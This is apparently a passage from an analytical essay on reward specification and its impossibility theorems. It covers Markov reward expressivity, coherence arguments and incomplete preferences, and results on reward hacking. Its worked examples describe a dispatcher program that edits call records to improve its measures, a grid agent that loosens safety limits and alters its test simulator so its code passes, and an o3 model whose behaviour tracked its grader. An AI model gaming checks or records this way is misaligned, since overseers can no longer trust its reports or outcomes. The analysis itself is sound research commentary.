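The other version assigns each pair of outcomes a probability that one is better than the other. Any complete ranking of the four worlds breaks at least one of the four links, so the probabilities of breaking them must add up to at least 1, and one of them must be at least 1/4. Eckersley shows that for a cycle with k links, the largest of these probabilities is at least 1/k.

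The theorem is weaker evidence against representing values as single numbers than Eckersley's conclusion suggests. Its contradiction follows from the four conditions and the transitivity of "better", without using any numbers. A partial order doesn't satisfy the conditions either. It leaves some options unranked where the conditions require a ranking, which is less bad than ranking them the opposite way, but a hospital still has to give the bed to somebody. Eckersley calls the need to choose between unranked options the largest difficulty with his proposal. His suggestions include doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and looking for a clearly better option, but he considers none of them ideal. He also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will nearly always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will leave others alone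 unless those others threaten a wide range of goals.

### A task that no memoryless reward can express

People can always dispute whether two goods are incomparable, but Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found a limit on reward that applies even when the designer knows exactly what behaviour is acceptable. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, they studied Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step, such as the present state and action. They showed that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one.

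Suppose the ambulance service alternates day and night shifts, so that half of all shifts are at night whatever the dispatcher does. On each shift the program can use rule *a*, which sends the nearest ambulance, or rule *b*, which sends the district's own. Crews can work with either rule but make mistakes when the two shifts use different ones. The service therefore wants the same action in both states and doesn't mind which. Write J(ab) for the average reward per shift when the program uses *a* by day and *b* by night:

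J(ab) = ½ r(day, a) + ½ r(night, b)

The other three policies have similar formulas. Adding them in pairs gives

J(aa) + J(bb) = J(ab) + J(ba)

because each side is half the sum of the same four rewards. If both good policies scored higher than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no reward of this kind can do what the service wants. Abel and colleagues give the mirror image of this example, in which the agent should use each action in exactly one state, and mention the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid.

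The service can still get good behaviour by rewarding rule *a* on both shifts, because *aa* then scores highest and the dispatcher follows it. But it can't leave the choice of rule open while discouraging the mixtures. This could cause trouble if the service fitted a reward to people's ratings. If raters gave 1 to each consistent policy and 0 to each mixed one, the best-fitting Markov reward would give all four policies a score of ½, so it wouldn't discourage the program from confusing the crews.

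Abel and colleagues also tested how often such tasks occur. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, usually with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble the tasks people care about, so this doesn't establish how often real designers meet the problem. They also describe an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a known, finite environment or reports that none exists. But they prove that even when a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know where the agent will work before choosing its reward.

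### What memory changes

The limit disappears if the reward can depend on the previous shift as well as the current one. If the dispatcher receives 1 for each shift on which it uses the same rule as on the shift before, and 0 otherwise, then after the first shift *aa* and *bb* earn 1 every time, and *ab* and *ba* earn nothing. The reward is still a single number. The service could get the same result by storing the last rule as part of the state. How often each state occurs would then depend on what the dispatcher does, so the two sums would no longer have to match.

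Bowling and colleagues showed that any preferences satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms yield a reward that depends on the whole history. They also identified which preferences can be represented by a reward that doesn't depend on earlier steps. When rewards are not discounted, their additional axiom requires an agent facing a coin toss between two histories to be indifferent about which one has a given step added at its beginning. The service is not indifferent. If the step is a day shift under rule *a*, and the two histories are a night under *a* and a night under *b*, then adding the step to the first history produces a consistent pair, while adding it to the second produces a mixed one. The service prefers the consistent pair.

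The failure is therefore structural for memoryless rewards, but not for scalar rewards in general. No choice of numbers removes it, because a memoryless reward can't depend on what happened earlier. Promises raise the same problem, since the value of delivering a parcel on Friday depends on whether someone promised it for Friday. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use promises to argue against reward functions, though they accept that utility functions over long sequences can handle them.

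The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so Abel and colleagues doubt that a reward over whole histories is a reasonable thing to learn. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited resources might not be able to compute one. Designers can instead store the few past facts that matter. A reward machine, for example, tracks which stage of a task the agent has reached and bases the reward on that stage. But the designer must know which facts to store, and leaving one out misspecifies the objective in a new way.

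Two rewards can also express the dispatcher's task without any memory. The first gives +1 for rule *a* by day and −1 for rule *a* by night, and the second does the reverse. The service accepts only policies that average at least zero on both. The consistent policies average exactly zero on each, while each mixed policy averages below zero on one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several rewards can characterize any set of deterministic policies, which a single Markov reward can't do.

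Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power requires violating at least one of the axioms. Suppose the service wants to maximize its on-time share while giving crews at least ten hours' rest on average.

| Roster | Calls on time | Hours of rest |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10 |
| B | 90% | 8 |
| C | 60% | 13 |

The service prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. A coin toss between A and C averages 11.5 hours, and one between B and C averages 10.5. Both averages satisfy the limit, so the service prefers the toss that includes B for its higher on-time share, 75 percent compared with 70. These preferences violate the independence axiom.

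This reversal could be a reason to reject either the limit or the axiom. A paramedic who slept eight hours gets no benefit from the chance that the coin might have landed the other way, so the reversal seems to be a fault in this particular rule. Requiring ten hours on every roster would avoid it. That would not justify the axioms in general, because preferential gaps violate completeness, and changing the rest limit has no bearing on that.

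### Whether a rational agent can have gaps

If rationality required complete preferences, gaps in an agent's preferences would be a defect, and an advanced machine might be expected to lose them. Several writers on AI safety have relied on what they call coherence arguments. They reason that an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, which leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They conclude that a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies and so act like an expected-utility maximizer.

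In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the starting point. He notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not refer to dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete preferences.

Thornley uses small changes to distinguish a gap in preferences from indifference. Someone indifferent between two ten-dollar pots will take the first if a dollar is added to it. Someone torn between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be torn if the egg comes with a dollar. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the conditions under which tests like this reveal incomplete preferences, and finds that the tests need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

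The usual argument that gaps are irrational is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Let A+ be the egg with a dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A and has a gap between B and each of the other two.

1. The agent has A+, and a trader offers B in exchange. The agent doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may accept.
2. The trader then offers A in exchange for B. The agent doesn't prefer B to A, so it may accept again.

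It now has A, although it could have kept A+ and knew in advance what the trader would offer.

Thornley replies that the agent's preferences permit these trades but don't force it to make both. It can follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, it refuses A and keeps the album. He argues that this policy makes an agent immune to every money pump for completeness, and that the agent never has to act against its preferences, provided it knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices and has transitive strict preferences.

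The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent has turned down X, the policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X, and the agent is therefore forced to take Z even though it prefers Y to Z. Then Z is also worse than X, so everything still available is worse than X. An agent that foresaw this would have taken X in the first place.

Johan Gustafsson, the leading defender of completeness, claims in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) to have compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence. His arguments rely on decision-tree separability, the principle that the rational choice at any point depends only on the options still open. By this principle, if the agent may swap B for A when it has no history with the trader, it may also do so after giving up A+. Thornley's policy violates the principle because it makes the agent's choices depend on an option that is no longer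 available. The principle has some everyday appeal, since people often advise each other to forget sunk costs.

Thornley replies that Gustafsson asks what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what machines will do. A machine that remembers which options it has turned down loses nothing by using that memory. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and take the success of policies that use this kind of memory as evidence that rationality doesn't require separability. They also report that the philosopher Petersen has turned the policy into a formal rule of choice. Thornley seems to have the stronger argument about machines, because neither designers nor competitors have a reason to change an agent that avoids every loss.

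Gustafsson has also discussed whether apparent gaps in a person's preferences are real. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) considers a person comparing a career as a clarinettist with one in law, who wants to judge neither career at least as good as the other. The person's preferences may be incomplete, or they may be indeterminate. If they are indeterminate, a defender of completeness could say that the person has a complete ranking but that it isn't settled which one.

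Other defenders say that decision theory describes only behaviour, and that an agent following Thornley's policy behaves as if its preferences were complete. This isn't quite right if the utility function is over the egg, the album and the dollar. The agent may take either option in a fresh choice between A+ and B, or between B and A, so all three would need the same utility, yet it always takes A+ over A. A utility function over histories can reproduce this behaviour by giving a low value to ending up with A after refusing A+. But even a brick maximizes some utility function over histories, so the claim that the agent maximizes utility in this sense is nearly empty.

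In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth offers a theorem to clear up confusions about coherence arguments. It concerns an agent whose values depend on the state of its world at a final time. That world is deterministic, so the theorem bears more directly on how an agent ranks outcomes than on whether it weighs risks by expected utility.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. One drawback is the computation required. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the axioms, so it must approximate them. Bales also argued that even a proof that advanced AI maximizes expected utility would reveal little about its goals.

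*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends the relevance of coherence arguments against objections of this last kind. Grace calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain outcomes more likely. Her title claims only a force toward such behavior, which is compatible with Bales's view that full coherence has limited benefits. A machine that regularly lost resources through inconsistent choices would probably face pressure to change, but Thornley's policy suggests that it could stop the losses and keep the gaps in its preferences.

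### What designers would still have to specify

Dropping expected utility removes some failures, but designers still have to state what is valuable, and they can still get it wrong. Suppose the dispatcher's service stops weighting its two measures, and the program now ranks one option above another only if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Relabelling hard calls gave a higher on-time share than honest dispatch but a lower survival share, so the program ranks neither above the other. Leaving hard calls off the record matched or beat both options on each measure, so the program ranks it above both.

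Honest dispatch and relabelling become incomparable, so the ordering no longer favours relabelling, but it doesn't favour honest dispatch either. Leaving hard calls off the record ranks above both, though it helps patients least. The program follows a partial order and never reduces the two values to one number, yet it still chooses the worst option because it can edit the records that both measures come from.

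The service could add a third measure, the number of incoming calls that reach the record. All three options are then incomparable, so the service has to decide what the program should do when it can't rank them. If the rule is to keep the current practice unless another option is clearly better, a program that starts out honest stays honest. This is an improvement, but it depends on choosing the right third measure and a good starting point.

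Gaps in an agent's preferences are most useful when the problem comes from the agent ranking too many outcomes against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an assistant that has a different reward for each instruction and adds up its rewards over time. Such an assistant gets more reward by persuading its user to ask for easier things. They propose that the assistant should rank two courses of events only if the same instructions arrive at the same times in both. It would still try to carry out each instruction well, but would have no preference about which instructions it received. This removes an incentive created by the form of the objective, so the view is right in this case that the form matters. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into systems at scale, and that there may be ways to make agents with complete preferences safe. The assistant could also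 still game the reward for any single instruction.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to use the standards of a role leaves a similar task. They point out that developers who train language models on human ratings already ask raters whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, so these methods in effect teach the standards of a role, even though they are described as teaching preferences. Raters can still misjudge what meets the standard. If most of them overlook antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgments will probably cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more say to the people most affected by such material. This may well produce better ratings, but the developer then has to decide who those people are.

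## What the impossibility theorems prove

Abel and colleagues proved that a memoryless reward can't express certain tasks. More often, a correct reward exists, but the designer has written down a slightly different one. Three theorems, one from 2022 and two from 2026, deal with that situation. Their central proofs seem sound, so their significance depends on whether their assumptions fit real systems and how bad an outcome must be to count as a failure.

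### Rewards that disagree about some pair of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by the policies they favour. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of policy π under one reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the other. They call the pair of rewards hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

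J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards conflict if an agent could change its policy in a way that does better by the first and worse by the second. A pair trivially avoids this conflict if one reward is constant, and so scores every policy equally, or if both rewards rank all policies in the same order. The theorem states that no other pair avoids it if the agent can choose its action probabilities freely. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and a reward that depends only on the current step, but nothing about how the environment works.

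Suppose an agent makes a single choice among three actions.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 1 with probability 0.6, otherwise action 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Both rewards rank action 1 first, action 2 second and action 3 last. But moving from action 2 to the 60/40 mix raises the agent's proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowers its true reward from 0.9 to 0.6.

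A mix that takes action 1 with probability c earns c under both rewards. Action 2 earns 0.5 under the proxy and 0.9 under the true reward, so any mix with c between 0.5 and 0.9 is better than action 2 under the proxy but worse under the true reward. The two rewards avoid this disagreement only if they place action 2 at the same point between the best and worst actions, in which case they rank every mix the same way.

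For longer tasks, Skalse and colleagues use the same argument on whole policies, provided the agent can remember a coin toss made at the start. Without memory the argument breaks down. In a corridor, an agent that tosses a coin once and then keeps walking left or right reaches an end, while one that tosses a coin at every step wanders about the middle. For memoryless policies, they rely instead on the fact that the expected return is a weighted sum,

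J(π) = Σ r(s, a) × F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. If the agent can adjust its probabilities a little in every direction, it can also adjust these counts in every direction. Unless the proxy and the true reward increase in exactly the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other.

Even among policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, the proxy and the true reward can rank policies differently. In the example, taking action 1 with probability 0.8 and action 2 otherwise earns 0.90 by the proxy and 0.98 by the true reward. Taking action 1 with probability 0.91 and action 3 otherwise earns 0.91 by both, so it scores higher than the first policy by the proxy but lower by the true reward. The disagreement matters less here, though, because any policy within 0.1 of the best by this proxy is also within 0.1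 of the best by the true reward.

### The same fact about utility functions

The argument about mixes relies only on the fact that the reward of a mix is the average of the rewards of its parts. Expected utility has the same property, so the argument also applies to lotteries. The traveller who is indifferent between Bangkok and a three-in-four chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, places Bangkok at 0.75 on a scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. A proxy utility function that placed Bangkok at 0.6 would rank a two-in-three chance of Cardiff above Bangkok, while the traveller would prefer Bangkok. Two non-constant utility functions avoid all such reversals only if one is a positive linear rescaling of the other.

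For lotteries, the theorem on hackable rewards restates the uniqueness clause of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which decision theorists have known since 1944. It therefore applies to formal decision procedures as much as to reward learners. Skalse and colleagues add a proof that the result also holds for agents without memory, in every finite environment.

Errors of belief have a similar effect. An agent's model of its environment may be wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each state. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), if the agent can use policies with memory, any error that changes the ranking of policies reverses the order of some pair, unless all policies are equally good under either the agent's model or the true one. The existence of such a pair doesn't mean that every agent with an imperfect model will fail.

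### Agents with a limited set of policies

Reversals are avoidable if the agent has only finitely many policies, for instance because it always takes the same action in the same state. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward and any finite set of policies, some non-constant proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward but never reverses its ordering of any two. If the agent in the example can't randomize, (1, 0, 0) is such a proxy. It ties actions 2 and 3, which the true reward separates, but never ranks a worse action above a better one.

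*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in this result, which fails when the visit counts F of all the policies lie on a single line. Suppose the agent's only policies are action 1, action 3 and the 60/40 mix of the two. The mix always earns an amount between what the two actions earn, so a reward that isn't constant can rank the three policies in only two ways, one the reverse of the other.

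The result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but a designer may not find it. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean any of three rooms, each worth 1 to its owner. If the robot is rewarded for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it never prefers a less valuable set of rooms to a more valuable one. If it is rewarded for the attic alone, it prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth twice as much. Roughly, a designer can safely leave rooms out of this reward if their combined value is no greater than that of the least valuable room it includes.

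Even the safe version is safe only if the robot does not act at random. If the robot switches from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time and nothing otherwise, its average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.5, but its average true reward falls from 1 to 0.5. Q-learners that explore and most language models choose partly at random, so the theorem about unrestricted policies is more relevant to them.

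### What a reversal costs

In the three-action example, action 1 is best under both rewards, so an agent that fully optimizes the proxy also gets the highest possible true reward. On the way, it might move from action 2 to the 60/40 mix and lose 0.3 of true reward, then more than recover the loss. "Hackable" means that some change raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. It doesn't imply that the agent will ever make that change or end up worse off.

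Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict test because nobody can predict which policies a training process will pass through. They concede that it may be too strict. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change instead, and its reward counts as hackable because it ranks that outcome below clean dishes. No dishwashing robot is likely to discover such a policy. They infer from their theorem that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to broad human values, so a reward must encode those values or risk being hacked. They warn that this inference has limits, and the dishwashing example weakens it.

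A later definition by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues avoids the problem. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it calls a proxy hackable only if optimizing it gives a lower true return than the reference policy does. If the reference policy is to take action 2, the three-action proxy is not hackable, since optimizing it raises the true reward from 0.9 to 1.

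In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose comparing an agent's performance with a baseline value, the value of what would happen if nobody deployed it. If the true reward without an agent were 0.3, even the 60/40 mix would be an improvement. A robot that knocks over a vase does worse than the baseline without causing a catastrophe, so they add a much lower reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. They then measure how far the agent has moved the world from the baseline towards that point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available.

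Experiments also show that agents do not always hack a hackable reward. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and others trained agents on hand-built faulty rewards. The agents hacked the reward in five of nine settings, although almost any faulty reward counts as hackable under the theorem.

The theorem supports one of the four meanings of "structural", that every such system fails in some environment. If the proxy ranks two policies in the wrong order, an agent that maximizes it will choose the worse one in any situation that offers only those two. For example, an agent with the three-action proxy would choose the 60/40 gamble over taking action 2 with certainty if those were its only options. The theorem doesn't establish that a system will fail in the environment where people use it, or that more capable systems fail more.

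### Effort that moves to what the evaluator measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of the results. Incentives based on the measured results draw effort away from the other tasks. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the model to AI agents and concludes that reward hacking is "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug".

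They begin with four axioms that they think no alignment researcher should deny:

- The quality of an agent's work has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent has limited resources.

Quality in each dimension rises with effort, but at a diminishing rate. The designer values each dimension with some weight w, and the evaluation rewards each measured dimension with some weight r. Wang and Huang then assume that the agent divides its effort as if its own weights were

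measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

The alignment gap, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designer's objective, which the agent has partly adopted. The theorem is that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the designer would want, and that the total value of its work is below the best it could have achieved.

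Suppose the ambulance service values speed and careful treatment equally, with a weight of 1 each, but measures and rewards only speed, also with a weight of 1. Quality in each dimension is the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. An even split is best, with a value of √0.5 + √0.5 = 1.414. If λ is 0.5, the agent gives speed a weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 and treatment a weight of 0.5. With square-root returns, the agent's best split is proportional to the squares of the weights, 1 to 0.25, so it spends 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on treatment. The value falls to √0.8 + √0.2 = 1.342, a loss of about 5 percent.

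The theorem holds because every unmeasured dimension loses the same fraction of its weight, while every measured one loses less or gains. The agent therefore shifts effort from the unmeasured dimensions to the measured ones. Only one division of effort is best, so this shift leads to a worse result.

### How much the theorem assumes

The size of the loss depends heavily on λ.

| λ | Effort on speed | Effort on treatment | Value | Loss |
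|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.414 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.412 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.342 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.095 | 23% |

A λ above zero means that the agent gives measured dimensions extra weight because they are measured. This premise already contains much of the conclusion, since an agent with the wrong relative weights will divide its effort wrongly. The theorem mainly adds the direction of the error.

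Wang and Huang defend the premise by arguing that all alignment training would be useless if effort didn't respond to evaluation. But this shows only that evaluation affects the agent during training. Training could in principle teach an agent to weigh speed and treatment exactly as the service does, and λ would then be zero even though evaluation had thoroughly shaped the agent. Turner made the same distinction between what reward does to a network and what the network pursues.

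Wang and Huang suggest measuring λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. The promise experiment on o3 by Højmark and colleagues is close to this test. The later version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, so λ seems to have been well above zero for that model and task.

The paper seems not to have drawn a published reply yet, but its own formulas show some of its limits. Wang and Huang define a distortion index for each dimension, the agent's weight divided by the true weight, which developers could estimate before deploying a system. In their explanation, models flatter people because the reward overweights user satisfaction when raters can't tell an unwelcome truth from a pleasing error. One corollary wrongly states that an agent underinvests in a measured dimension whenever the index is below 1. Underinvestment actually depends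 on how that dimension's index compares with the others. If the service in the worked case rewards speed with a weight of 0.9 instead of 1, the index for speed is 0.95, yet the agent still spends 0.78 of its effort on speed, far more than the ideal 0.5.

Wang and Huang's second theorem is about agents that use tools. They add an axiom that each tool adds a dimension of quality and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add another, because an agent can combine two tools badly even if it uses each one well. The number of dimensions then grows with the square of the number of tools. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than that, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero. They conclude that hacking grows more severe "structurally and without bound".

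The axiom implies the fall in coverage but not the growth in severity. Suppose one in five pairs of tools interacts, the developer measures one dimension per tool, all dimensions matter equally, and λ and the reward weights are the same as in the worked case.

| Tools | Dimensions | Share measured | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 | 53% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 1,090 | 9% | 3.3% |
| 1,000 | 100,900 | 1% | 0.5% |

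The loss shrinks because the agent treats all unmeasured dimensions alike, and soon nearly every dimension is unmeasured. Wang and Huang's proof assumes that distortion increases as coverage falls, which can happen under other assumptions. For example, an agent that cared only about its score (λ = 1) would lose 90 percent of the value with 1,000 tools. So the danger they attribute to tools depends at least as much on what the agent cares about as on the tools.

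They also answer the objection that one evaluator could judge the agent's work as a whole, arguing that a single score provides only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is inside. This confuses the number of scores with the number of things a score depends on. In their own model, the designer's objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the dimensions, and an agent rewarded with that number would divide its effort perfectly. In practice, though, there may be no evaluator that can compute it.

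Within its assumptions, the first theorem supports the strongest of the four claims, that every such system fails, but its definition of failure is mild. Compared with an agent that made no effort, which would produce nothing, the agent in the worked case does a great deal of good, producing a value of 1.342. Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only part of a proof, that beyond some level of capability an agent might gain more by making its work hard to evaluate than by working, and that further capability could then leave its designer worse off.

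### How much a designer would have to specify

Van Roy's three-state example showed that a small error can be disastrous in a badly chosen environment. He went further with Henrik Marklund and Alex Infanger in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, where they studied how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it.

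An agent chooses a policy, and the environment returns an outcome. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward before anyone knows which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

In this model, a catastrophe is a result worse than some threshold between two reference points. The first is the best result an agent could achieve without knowing anything about the environment or people's preferences. An untrained humanoid robot, for instance, falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the average result when a highly capable agent maximizes a reward unrelated to human preferences. Such an agent might make the world uninhabitable for people.

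Theorem 1 gives the least information that the proxy must contain for the average result to reach the threshold. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The bound is

bits needed ≥ (1/a) × D

D = t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))

Here t is the threshold. The baseline term b is the average true reward from maximizing an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The attainability a is the probability that a capable agent would succeed if it tried to produce the outcome that is easiest to reach.

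With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes.

The factor D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome when most outcomes are unsafe. The factor 1/a arises because the designer's intended safe outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs alternatives. Suppose all outcomes fall into a million groups and the environment will make exactly one group possible, but nobody knows which. The proxy must then rank a safe outcome near the top in a large share of the groups. Knowing what is safe in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the designer has to supply about 2.33 bits for each of the million groups. A designer who could wait to see which group was possible would only need to supply information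 about that group.

### When the bound is prohibitive

A requirement of 0.3 megabytes is manageable, since a short novel takes up about as much space. If the designer provides only choices between pairs of outcomes, each choice supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million choices. Providing that many would be laborious but feasible. The table shows how the bound changes with its inputs, with the threshold fixed at 0.5.

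| Baseline term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 0.3 megabytes |
| 0.000001 | one in a million | 1.1 megabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a billion | 0.3 gigabytes |
| 0.01 | one in a trillion | 0.3 terabytes |

D grows only logarithmically as safe outcomes become rarer, so even a large drop in their number changes it little. Making each outcome harder to reach has a large effect. The bound is prohibitive only if even the most attainable outcome has a tiny chance of being possible.

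*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues that real outcomes are like this. In its main example, an agent maintains the software of an electricity grid, and an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs. Any single record is very unlikely to be attainable. The paper suggests that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a full contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which may be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it. For D to reach one terabyte, the baseline term would have to be about 2^(−16 trillion).

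Suppose the grid agent is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could rule out either trick after noticing it, but according to the paper, there are too many tricks to rule out in advance.

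### The independence assumptions

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a designer dislikes a ten-minute blackout would reveal nothing about whether they dislike an eleven-minute one. People's preferences don't work this way, and the paper acknowledges the limitation.

Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and different cells remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the chance of reaching *some* outcome in the most attainable cell. The paper argues that this chance may be no larger than before, because reaching the cell is as hard as reaching any one outcome in it if the environment has no randomness and similar outcomes are possible or impossible together.

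The size of the bound then depends on that assumption. Suppose a cell contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being possible. If either all of them are possible or none are, the attainability of the cell is still one in a million and the bound is 2.3 million bits. If instead each is possible independently of the rest, the chance that at least one is possible is about 63 percent, and the bound falls to 3.7 bits. The first case is plausible for a cell of nearly identical records, while the second is closer to a broad category such as "the grid keeps running", which a capable agent could achieve in many ways. If people's preferences mostly concern broad categories, the theorem requires very little information.

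Both theorems also assume that what people value is independent of which outcomes the agent can bring about. Marklund and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Humans need oxygen and the air contains it because they evolved on Earth. People have also spent a long time learning to want what the world can provide and changing the world to provide what they want. The proofs rely on independence and don't establish how far the bound would fall without it.

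Outside critics don't seem to have addressed the theorem yet, but its form improves on that of the other two results. It concerns the average outcome across environments, so it doesn't depend on choosing an unlucky environment, and it compares the agent with harmless inaction instead of the best possible agent.

### Goldilocks' Law

In this model the danger comes from competence, because an agent that knew nothing about the grid couldn't disable it. Theorem 3, which the paper calls Goldilocks' Law, concerns agents between the two extremes. It states that however few bits the designer supplies, some proxy within that limit and some level of optimization pressure will make the agent do better, on average, than an uninformed one. The only condition is that policies that look equally good to an uninformed agent sometimes differ in their actual results.

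The proof starts with an agent that picks at random among those policies and then shifts its probabilities slightly towards the ones with higher proxy reward. If the proxy is a weak signal of the true reward plus unrelated noise, the noise cancels out on average while the signal remains, so the first small shift increases the expected true reward.

A numerical example shows what can happen as optimization pressure increases. An agent has 1,000 policies. The true reward is 0.6 for 600 of them and 0.4 for another 399, and the proxy reward equals the true reward for all 999. The last policy has a proxy reward of 1 but a true reward of −1. The agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to e^(β × proxy reward), where β is the optimization pressure.

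| β | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| 20 | −0.73 |

At β = 5 the agent mostly chooses better ordinary policies, and at β = 20 it chooses the trick about 83 percent of the time.

Together, Theorem 1 and Goldilocks' Law support the claim that failure grows with capability, at least for agents that maximize a fixed objective containing too little information. Goldilocks' Law is less reassuring than it may sound, because it promises only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. The improvement may be tiny, and the theorem gives no way to tell from the proxy's own scores where to stop. (Developers already limit pressure by various regularization methods.)

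### Objectives that judge actions

The theorems cover only "consequentialist" rewards, the term in the paper's title for rewards that depend only on outcomes. They exclude rewards that depend on what the agent does, which the paper calls deontological, such as rewards for imitating people's actions. For the ambulance service, a reward for fast arrivals is consequentialist, while a rule against the dispatcher editing call records is deontological.

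The restriction is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that its results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development. Developers train language models partly by imitation, and people who rate a model's answers are judging what the model did. Counting the agent's own actions as part of the outcome would bring such objectives within the definition. But an agent can nearly always refrain from editing a record, so the outcomes in which it refrains form a cell with an attainability close to 1. If the true reward depended only on whether the agent refrains, the bound would be about 2.3 bits.

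Judging actions has a drawback, as the paper states, because the designer must know which actions are right. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can reward an agent for curing it, but not for taking the right actions to do so. A list of forbidden actions can also leave gaps. For example, a dispatcher that may not edit records can learn to leave calls out of them.

The theorems also assume that the agent keeps maximizing its proxy while people use it. Developers usually train a system for a limited time and then deploy it with fixed parameters. Such a system no longer explicitly optimizes anything, and the paper leaves open under what conditions it would behave as though it did.

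## Which failures the two kinds of system share

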